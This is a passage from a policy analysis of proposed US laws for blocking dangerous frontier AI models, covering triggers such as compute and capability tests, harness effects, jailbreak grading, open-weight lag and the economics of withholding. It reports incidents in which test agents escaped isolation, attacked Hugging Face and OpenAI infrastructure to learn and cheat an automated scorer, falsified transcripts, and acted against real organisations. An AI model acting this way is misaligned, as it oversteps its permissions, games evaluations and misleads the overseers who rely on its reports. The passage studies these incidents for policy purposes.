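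Anthropic's draft would be slower. Suppose the evaluator finds the gap on day 50, completes its assessment on day 55 and uses the full 72 hours to report it. The department gets the report on day 58, takes a week to prepare its case and files on day 65. If the judge takes two weeks, the order comes on day 79, almost three weeks after the attacks began. The attacks themselves might finally prove that the risk is imminent. The company might well act earlier voluntarily, but the law would not have required it to.

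Suppose CAISI has a 20-day deadline under OpenAI's plan, and it expires on day 30 with the test half finished. The company releases the model. Even if CAISI had worked twice as fast and found the gap on day 30, the company could still have released it.

The results depend heavily on how fast the testers work. If they needed only 15 days, they would find the gap on day 25. The company could not then get approval under MONITOR, and officials could block the model under SAFE or the revised FRONTIER bill before anyone outside had used it. A judge could in theory also stop it in time, though five days would leave little time for a ruling. Much of the difference between a licence and a veto therefore appears only when testing runs late, and an agency with enough good testers would need the stricter default less often.

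But if the filters have no gap, MONITOR would delay a useful model by 20 days while the verifier finished, and SAFE might keep the company's own researchers from using it for 40 days. The July FRONTIER text, Anthropic's draft and OpenAI's plan would cause no delay.

### Could liability do the job instead?

The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, a proposal that Hashim and colleagues call ambitious. If an agent broke into a hospital's network while trying to finish an unrelated task, the hospital could presumably sue the developer. The draft seems less suited to cases where a criminal asks a model for an exploit and gets one, because the model is then doing what its user intended. It may therefore do least about misuse, where companies already have the weakest reasons to be careful.

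Some prefer liability to a veto, and Anthropic leaned toward liability in its objections to California's SB 1047. A developer usually knows its model better than any official does, and if it expects to pay for the damage, officials don't have to tell it which precautions to take.

The release game described earlier shows how likely a firm must think it is to pay damages before liability deters it from releasing. A firm that released its model while its rival held back gained $40 million and did $1 billion of damage. Liability would deter it if it saw more than a 4 percent chance of having to pay in full. If the rival had already released, the firm gained $58 million by following and added only $200 million of damage. The chance would then have to be above 29 percent, assuming the court charged the firm only for the damage it added. That seems hard to reach, because victims of a cyberattack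 often can't tell which model the attacker used.

That problem, and the limit on what a company could pay after a very large disaster, are good reasons to have a veto as well as liability. Liability would still be useful because a regulator will sometimes approve a dangerous model, and a developer that can still be sued has reason to keep looking for faults after approval. Congress would have to decide whether approval protects a company in court. If approval does protect it, the developer could be less careful with a licence than without one.

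### What stands in the way

Any of these bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Schiff introduced MONITOR only a month before that date. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control Congress from January, which should help, since most of the sponsors are Democrats. But President Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

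Whether federal law should override state law may be the hardest thing to agree on. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the FRONTIER Act's June forerunner the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. All three current proposals leave stronger state laws in place. Jacobs calls hers "a floor – not a ceiling". In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response to a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, Londono (2026) insists that a federal law must replace state rules because a patchwork is costly and confusing.

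None of the state laws bans a release, so replacing them with a federal veto would strengthen the power to stop a model. But states would lose the chance to pass stricter laws later, which matters more if the federal law is hard to update. Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft would go further and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Other members of Congress have proposed narrower or much broader powers. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Such an order could limit the damage after something went wrong, but the bill would not require anyone to examine a model before release. Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*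 (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence and a new cabinet department to police the industry.

The Senate's leaders have been working on a compromise. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) gave the terms that Reuters had learned from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most capable models would have to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

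The negotiators were Cruz, the Republican Senate majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. By mid-September they had published no text and were still arguing about who should run the tests. Hashim and colleagues did not count their bill among the serious proposals on the table in December, but it is the only one of these plans to have involved the majority leader. It would have let companies go to court after a block, whereas Anthropic's draft requires the government to go to court first. That difference matters if a model is already helping attackers, because the senators' bill would keep it offline during the court case.

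## How would a law decide which capabilities must be withheld?

A law has to define which models count as dangerous before an authority can block them. Lawmakers can choose among four main triggers: the amount of computation used in training, scores on capability tests, an estimate of the harm a release would cause, and a safety case, which is the developer's structured argument that release is safe.

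| Trigger | What it measures | Why it goes out of date | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations that went into the model | Developers learn to get the same ability from fewer operations | Above the line the law applies; in the EU the developer may try to show that it should not |
| Capability tests | What testers managed to make the model do | Models outgrow the tests, and better software gets more out of the same model | Whoever runs the tests must show that the model reached the threshold |
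| Estimated harm | How likely and how large the damage would be | Attackers, defences and rival models change | Usually the authority must show that the risk is too high |
| Safety case | How well evidence supports the claim that a particular use is safe | A change to the model, its safeguards or its users can undermine the argument | The developer must show that the risk is low enough |

As Toh and Jain point out, companies' safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, while regulators have used compute as a proxy.

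### Training compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and a compute threshold doesn't require agreement on what makes a model dangerous. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what it must consider: whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute is simple to use and can be estimated in advance, but it is harder for outsiders to verify because companies usually keep their figures secret.

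The EU counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, as well as pretraining, toward its threshold of 10^25 operations, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*. The threshold mainly determines whether the developer or the Commission has the burden of proof. A developer whose model exceeds it can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities pose none, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but it then has to make the case itself.

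American rules have mostly used a threshold of 10^26 training operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) described that figure as above the frontier at the time, so it would cover only later and presumably stronger models. Some of those models have nonetheless fallen below it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that this count includes the later stages of training. A commenter there notes that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded the threshold.

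McCandlish also blamed the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Pho (2026) likewise reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply. The threshold may not be the only reason, since the law's definition of an incident generally requires actual harm. But California's legislators had seen the danger of a fixed threshold, writing in findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks too.

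Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, objects that this is about a hundredth of the compute used for the leading models and would burden smaller firms (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). A revenue test like California's would answer much of that objection, though it would also exempt a small firm with a dangerous model. Europe's experience does suggest that this threshold would cover many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it.

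Any fixed computation threshold will become outdated as training becomes more efficient. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* cites a rule of thumb that training efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in about four and a half years. Developers also have quicker ways to stay below a threshold. They can train a small model on a larger one's answers, or fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). They can also let a finished model work longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold rules and found that none imposes a duty based on that additional computation.

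Measuring the trained model instead of its inputs doesn't entirely solve this. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Companies would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but noted that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. Those effects can be large. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

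*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, which seems right. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that a training compute threshold works only if dangerous models need large, monitored computing clusters and models below the threshold stay harmless. McCandlish's figures make it hard to rely on models staying harmless below a threshold of 10^26.

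### Capability tests

A capability test more directly measures what the law is meant to control. An early draft of California's SB 1047 used one, according to LegiPlex. Before training a model, a developer would have had to determine whether it might come close to having a "hazardous capability", allowing a margin for safety and for possible later changes to the model. A developer that could not rule this out would have had further duties, including being able to shut the model down.

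The margin was sensible, because a test can prove that a model has a skill but not that it lacks one. The testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time, or the model may have done badly on purpose. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore prefers compute as the main trigger, with tests used to adjust the threshold. A law that named a particular benchmark would also need a new benchmark each time models solved the old one, and a regulator can replace a test faster than a legislature can.

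In November 2026, a report that Governor Newsom had commissioned recommended that California set the baseline standards itself, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents this as a way to stop companies from setting the standards. Testing at every stage would also reduce reliance on a single score from one week.

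### The software around the model

People rarely use a model alone. They connect it to software, often called a scaffold or harness, that splits up a task, runs other tools and checks the results. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues tested how much of a hacking score is due to that software in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026). They wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine deliberate flaws and some safe code that looked suspicious. They then had several copies of a small model (1.2 billion parameters) look for the flaws.

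The model's team found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a laptop, using conventional security tools and hand-made test material alongside the model. Without the hand-made material, the model pointed to two of the nine flawed lines and could not demonstrate any of the flaws by crashing the program. A tester who reported only the first result would have credited the model with work that ordinary tools had done.

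The perfect score means little by itself, because the researchers had refined their software through five versions against the same nine flaws. One early version scored 100 percent by reading the answers from comments in the code. The researchers base their argument on the gap between the two results, but that gap comes from one tiny program and one small model, so it doesn't show that good software could make a small model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. They did not test larger models and do not claim that the software matters more than the model.

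They also cite research that is more worrying for a regulator. Liu and colleagues tested the same model on 89 computer tasks with different publicly ranked harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. Its success rate ranged from about 20 to 80 percent depending on the harness. A regulator that tested the model in a weak harness could have passed it with a score of about 20 percent, and an outsider could have reached about 80 percent without retraining it. Liu and colleagues then had a program search for better harnesses for an open-weight model, using 192 specialised chips for a week. The resulting system found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser, two of them critical.

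A regulator should therefore publish the conditions of each test and treat the score as a minimum. Riegler and colleagues would go further and assign responsibility for assessing the combined system to whoever controls it and can foresee what it will do. European law does not clearly cover this person. Under the Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a model becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute, and adding a harness uses no training compute. The researchers accept that criminals would ignore such a duty, which they intend for evaluators, buyers and companies that rely on the scores.

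They also agree that restrictions still cause some delay, but think restrictions delay particular attacks on particular products more than they delay the spread of hacking skill. On 30 April, about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 71.4 percent on expert-level cyber tasks, against 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 completed the institute's simulated corporate attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10.

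This shows that one company's lead was short, but not that attackers had the skill. OpenAI also made its model refuse such work for most users, so the public still had some protection while both companies' safeguards held. The evidence is therefore at least as good a reason for a rule that covers every developer as it is for doubts about withholding.

Another objection is that most criminals could not build a good harness, so withholding the model would still stop them. Riegler and colleagues reply that policy is aimed mainly at states and organised groups, which have the expertise, and that anyone can use a harness once somebody publishes it. That is a fair point about the most capable attackers, but a rule that stopped only less capable ones would still prevent some attacks. The researchers also call restrictions necessary, though not sufficient.

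### Estimated harm

Harm is what the public cares about, and it's the hardest of the four to measure. A proper risk threshold combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. American state laws set a number for severity but not for likelihood.

When there is little evidence about a model's risk, the burden of proof matters more than the legal limit. Suppose a law forbade any release with expected damage above $10 million. One expert thinks a model has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $1 billion disaster, which makes the expected damage $1 million. Another puts the chance at 5 percent, which makes it $50 million. Neither expert can point to a record of similar disasters, so whichever side has to prove its case will probably fail. The model will probably be released if the authority must prove that the risk is above the limit, and withheld if the developer must prove that it is below.

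The estimate can also change while the model stays the same. It falls when software makers fix the flaws the model can exploit, and rises when somebody publishes a better harness.

### Safety cases

Engineers have long used safety cases for dangerous systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition, under which evidence must support a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The developer must keep the safety case up to date from early development until it retires the system. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports shifting the burden to the developer in this way, so that it must show safety in advance instead of waiting for someone else to find a failure.

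A safety case still needs a standard to meet. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a version in which the regulator sets the maximum risk and the developer argues that its product stays below it. The UK's AI Security Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI have sketched a safety case for hacking skills, based on the claim that a model cannot do serious damage. A developer could not honestly make that claim about Mythos Preview, so it would have to argue that its safeguards hold, which is much harder to show.

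Google DeepMind has published a safety case arguing that "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developers, could not cause severe harm when the company used its models internally. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) judged the case unsound because its own authors and outside reviewers had raised objections that nobody had resolved. The case also relied on people overseeing the model, although its authors had presented it as an argument about what the model was unable to do, and it did not cover use by customers. A regulator could not have approved a public release on the basis of this case. Outsiders found these gaps because the company had written down its reasoning, which it would not have needed to do if it had reported only a test score. An agency would need its own experts to find such gaps, or a well-written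 but unsound case might persuade it.

### The bare model or the safeguarded one?

Each of these triggers except compute can apply to the model alone or to the product with its filters and account checks, and the choice can reverse the result. A test without safeguards would show the same hacking skills in Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The bare model is the right one to test if someone may steal the weights, if the developer plans to publish them, or if staff will use the model without filters. For a hosted public product, the version with safeguards is closer to what an attacker would face. Testing only bare models could keep Fable 5 off the market however good its filters were, while testing only safeguarded products would miss the risks from theft and internal use. A law could use the bare test to decide whether a developer has any duties, and the safeguarded test to decide who may use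 the model.

The second answer may not last long. A newly found bypass reportedly led to the June order against Fable 5, yet by the end of the month CAISI had tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong", according to Riegler and colleagues. A new bypass or a badly adjusted filter could change that judgment the following week. Approval should therefore apply to a particular version and its safeguards, and the developer should have to report any serious bypass so that the authority can test again.

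Regulators would also have to decide which bypasses of a model's safeguards are serious. Riegler and colleagues ran 225 automated attacks on each of two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. An AI grader counted 60.9 percent of the attacks on GPT-4o and 40 percent of those on Claude as successes. A person who read the answers to those successful attacks found usable harmful content in 45.8 percent of all the attacks on GPT-4o and none of those on Claude. The AI grader had often counted neatly organised refusals as harmful help. Only one person read the answers, but three other automated graders also rated GPT-4o clearly worse. A rule that rejected any model with a failure rate of 30 percent or more would have blocked both models based on the first AI grader's results, but only GPT-4o based on the human reader's.

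After the June order, Anthropic proposed scoring the severity of a bypass from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much capability the bypass adds, how broadly it does so, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to discover. A bypass scores zero if a publicly available tool could do the same job in a reasonable time. This rule avoids punishing one company for a capability that is already public. But if a law adopted it, one careless release could lower the standard for every other developer, much as the clauses about rivals do in companies' own frameworks.

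### Two kinds of error

Any trigger will block some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Suppose 5 of 100 new models are dangerous, and a test blocks 90 percent of those but also 10 percent of the 95 harmless ones. On average, it blocks 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 harmless ones. Although the test classifies 90 percent of models correctly, about two-thirds of the models it blocks are harmless, because harmless models far outnumber dangerous ones.

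The regulator can move the threshold. A lenient threshold might catch 60 percent of dangerous models and flag 2 percent of harmless models, while a strict one might catch 98 percent of dangerous models and flag 30 percent of harmless ones.

| Setting | Dangerous models blocked | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Middle | 4.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
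| Strict | 4.9 | 0.1 | 28.5 |

The best setting depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose blocking a harmless model costs society $100 million in lost benefits. Moving from lenient to middle stops 1.5 more dangerous models but blocks 7.6 more harmless ones, at a cost of $760 million. That move is worthwhile if each dangerous release would cause more than about $510 million of damage. Moving from middle to strict stops only 0.4 more dangerous models and blocks 19 more harmless ones, so it is worthwhile only if each dangerous release would cause more than $4.75 billion of damage. A law could therefore reasonably be strict about help with a pandemic weapon and more lenient about a skill that leads to ordinary fraud.

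Screening models before they are tested can reduce the mistakes without changing the test's threshold. If a compute rule excused 50 of the harmless models from testing and none of the dangerous ones, the same middle test would block 4.5 of each kind, so half of the blocked models would be dangerous. But if the rule also excused a dangerous model that used little compute, no later test would catch it.

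Retesting the blocked models would also help. If the second test were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent, only about one harmless model would remain blocked, but the number of dangerous models that got through would rise from 0.5 to about 0.95. In practice, the two tests would probably share some mistakes, especially if both used the same harness.

### Can a rule separate attack from repair?

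Tests can measure a model's ability to find flaws separately from its ability to build attacks. A law could apply to models that reliably build attacks but not to those that only find flaws. Such a law would have covered Mythos Preview but not Claude Opus 4.6, which rarely produced a working exploit. This distinction won't help for long, though, if new models generally have both skills.

Once a model has both, the law has to regulate requests and answers instead, which is hard. According to Anthropic, the bypass behind the June order essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. A defender would make the same request, so a filter that blocked every such request would stop much of the repair work that the law was supposed to protect.

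Withholding only working exploits is more practical. A model could explain a flaw and write the repair for anyone, but produce a working exploit only for vetted users, roughly as OpenAI's access tiers already do. A skilled attacker could still build an exploit from the explanation. Even the repair shows where the flaw was, which endangers anyone who hasn't installed it yet. The rule would add work for attackers and stop some of the less skilled ones, but it could not keep them from learning about the flaw.

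Lawmakers could also require users to search only software they maintain or have permission to test. A company could check this for a bank's private code. Checking is harder for open-source code, because anybody can download a copy and a volunteer who maintains a small project may have no employer or contract to show. Some of these volunteers maintain code that banks and hospitals run, and lawmakers would have to choose between trusting them and making them wait for approval.

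## What would a ban on release fail to reach?

A ban on release applies when a developer offers a model to the public, so it does not cover the developer's own tests. It also does not bind companies outside the government's reach, and it cannot recall weights that somebody has already published.

### Models that nobody planned to release

In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. By 11 July, agents from the test were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack.

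Many of these agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. They had worked out how to produce the right answers, but expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained improperly. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to evade.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for a total of six days. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and they did not check OpenAI's own report. But they had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, so the rough scale seems reliable. They found that about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined contained small falsifications by the agents, so an inspector who relied only on a company's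 logs could be misled.

Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the internal model was the main driver. Agents also eventually gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. OpenAI (2026) described the internal model as a prototype "never intended for public release" and said it had since deactivated and encrypted the model.

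No rule about public release, whether enforced through licensing or an agency veto, would have applied to that prototype, because it was not being released. In its technical report, OpenAI argues that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. If so, a release law would have required protection for the products that already had it, but not for the prototype that lacked it.

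Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, broke into outside organisations during tests that summer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Incident Report* that its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and found that agents under test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI tests models with access to the open internet and with some safety filters off to find out the most they can do.

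That last case complicates proposals for a government to test every model before release. Tests must be permissive to be informative, and a permissive test of a capable model can itself do harm. A law that required more tests would need rules for containing them that also bind government testers.

### How long one company's lead lasts

In April, AISI found that GPT-5.5 was level with Claude Mythos Preview on expert cyber tasks. This suggests that when one company withholds a model, another company may match it after only about three weeks.

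The true lead was probably longer. Epoch AI notes that testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was very close to an early version, but the version Anthropic's partners received in April was much better at writing exploits. Many of the tests in the first comparisons were also too easy to separate the models. On Epoch AI's combined index of about fifteen cyber tests, the April version was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The uncertainty ranges overlap (3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5), so the lead could have been small. Still, AISI reported that the April version completed one hard simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it.

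AISI's scores also show how crude a threshold can be. GPT-5.5 scored just above 70 percent on the expert tasks and Mythos Preview just below. A law with a 70 percent threshold would therefore have covered GPT-5.5 but not Mythos Preview, which was probably more dangerous.

A general American ban would at least bind both OpenAI and Anthropic. The number of companies that may follow them is a harder problem. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI, like Anthropic's researchers, sees hacking skill as a by-product of general progress. A developer in any country where people build good coding models could therefore reach the threshold without trying to.

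### Kimi K3 and the lag of open weights

The Chinese developer Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to online users on 16 July 2026 and published its weights by the 27th, as promised. In between, the British and American testing bodies examined the model together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, until then the open-weight model with the strongest cyber skills.

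In one set of tasks, models had to build exploits for 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, counting partial progress, and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, the most serious outcome. The best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The other test was AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most capable models finished it six and seven times. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it access.

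They called these findings preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, so their estimate of its overall cyber skill comes only from the 41 exploit tasks. The simulated network was built with a route through it and had no defenders. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do at full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so the gap between what ordinary users could get from each product was smaller than the scores suggest.

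AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the delay more generally, comparing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, with closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. It put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. But on the simulated corporate network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model released seven months earlier that had not been at the frontier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used the newer GLM-5.3 and estimated a slightly longer lag from Epoch AI's index.

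The newest report, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says that Moonshot's next model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, although neither model completed the hardest one. AISI thinks the lag has stayed roughly the same, and notes that Mythos 5 is no longer Anthropic's most capable model.

| Open-weight model | Closed model or standard it matched | Type of test | Lag |
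|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models of January to September 2025 | Closed frontier | AISI's internal tests | 6–10 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier | Barry's index estimate | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026; weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | New simulated networks | 4 months, or 5 to the weights |

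Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so anyone with suitable hardware could download a model with comparable skill about seven months after Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and the lower end of that range was about right.

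The gap in ability between models can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. At the slower rate, a leading model could complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as a model six months behind could. At the faster rate, they would be about 2.4 times as long. Defenders with the best closed models would then have a bigger advantage for the same number of months.

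### What Chinese law requires

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) summarises the Chinese rules, chiefly the Interim Measures of 2023, which govern companies that offer generative AI to the public in China. These companies have duties about content, personal data, labelling and incidents. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithms. Research and internal use fall outside the rules' stated scope.

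None of the rules described here requires a developer to withhold a model because it is good at hacking. They govern services provided to users in China and give the government no way to recall copies of the weights held abroad. National policy also favours publication. China's 2025 action plan on AI governance called for cross-border open-source communities and safety rules that vary with risk.

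American policy is mixed as well. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan supported open-weight models, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review of cyber risk does not yet appear to cover such models. A strict American ban could leave the public with filtered American models and slightly less capable, unfiltered Chinese ones.

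### Who does withholding delay?

Whether such a ban would still be worth having depends on who has to wait for access. Commey's paper analyzes this question mathematically by comparing four policies for an existing model: keep it behind controlled access, give it to chosen defenders before publishing the weights, publish the weights at once with safeguards, or publish them with almost none.

Sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised gangs, can look for a substitute if a developer denies them access. They might steal the model's weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. Defenders can look for substitutes too, but many are small organisations with few options. Opportunists mostly use whatever is easy to get.

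In Commey's model, sophisticated attackers find an adequate substitute for a withheld capability at rate λ_S, and defenders at rate λ_D. The average wait is one divided by the rate, so with the paper's illustrative rates of 0.95 and 0.70 a year, attackers wait about 1.05 years and defenders 1.43. After one year, 61 percent of the attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would have a substitute. Whenever λ_S is higher than λ_D, withholding gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than defenders get.

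That does not make release the better choice, because opportunists have few substitutes and release would give them almost the full capability at once. In the simplest version of the calculation, let H be the yearly harm that sophisticated attackers do once they have the capability. Let G be the yearly value of everything else that release changes: better defence and other benefits, minus harm by opportunists and an allowance for being unable to recall the weights. Let ρ be the discount rate, which makes later effects count for less. Commey's condition for withholding to be better than release then comes to

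H × ρ / (λ_S + ρ) > G

The left side is the harm that delay prevents, and it shrinks as attackers find substitutes faster.

Suppose, with invented amounts, that sophisticated attackers would do $10 billion of harm a year. Release would bring $7 billion a year in extra defence and other benefits, and opportunists would do $3 billion of harm, so G is $4 billion. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, if attackers need four years on average to find a substitute, λ_S is 0.25 and delay is worth $5.8 billion a year, so withholding is better. If they need six months, λ_S is 2 and delay is worth $1.5 billion a year, so release is better. Release and withholding are equally good if attackers need about 1.9 years. But if opportunists would do $7 billion of harm, G falls to zero and withholding is better however quickly sophisticated attackers find a substitute.

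Much of the dispute about open weights is over that last number, G. The Next Web quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, as saying that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies in the same article that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Delangue's view implies a large G and Papadatos's a small or negative one, but nobody has measured it.

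Commey warns that the gap between two release dates is different from the time a particular attacker needs to put a substitute to use, so a lag of four to seven months does not settle the matter for release, even though it is far below 1.9 years. For example, Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips, more than most small criminals have. Once a good substitute is public, defenders and opportunists can use it as well. Both H's delay and the benefits in G then shrink, so withholding an equivalent American model would protect less but also sacrifice fewer benefits.

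### Is the head start long enough?

Giving defenders a model first helps only if they put protection in place before attackers get the capability. Let μ be the rate at which a defender does this and τ the length of the head start in years. Commey shows that the chance of being first is

μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

Anthropic's announcement came seven months before the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. With that head start and λ_S still at 0.95, a defender that needs about five months on average (μ = 2.5) has a 63 percent chance of being protected first. One that needs two years (μ = 0.5), as a hospital with old equipment might, has a 20 percent chance. Even an unlimited head start would raise the slow defender's chance only to 34 percent, because attackers would keep looking for other routes. Helping slow defenders install repairs could therefore do more good than prolonging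 secrecy.

Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent of them, giving defenders a head start in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and minimal safeguards in 6.8 percent. These percentages are not the probability that each policy is the right one. With a wider range of assumptions, controlled access rose to 32.3 percent, and with a narrower range it fell to 7.7 percent. The calculation helps show which facts would change the answer, but most of those facts are unknown.

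The Hugging Face break-in is one real example of a restriction delaying defenders. The company's response team first asked commercial models to analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2 on its own machines. Commey notes that the episode does not show how often this happens or how much time the team lost. It does show that safeguards can hinder a victim's response to an attack even when they did nothing to prevent it.

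### Acting before dangerous models spread

Commey starts from a model that already exists and assumes the developer must accept that substitutes will arrive. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments should prevent the substitutes from existing. It mainly concerns models that could cause a catastrophe directly or help build others that could.

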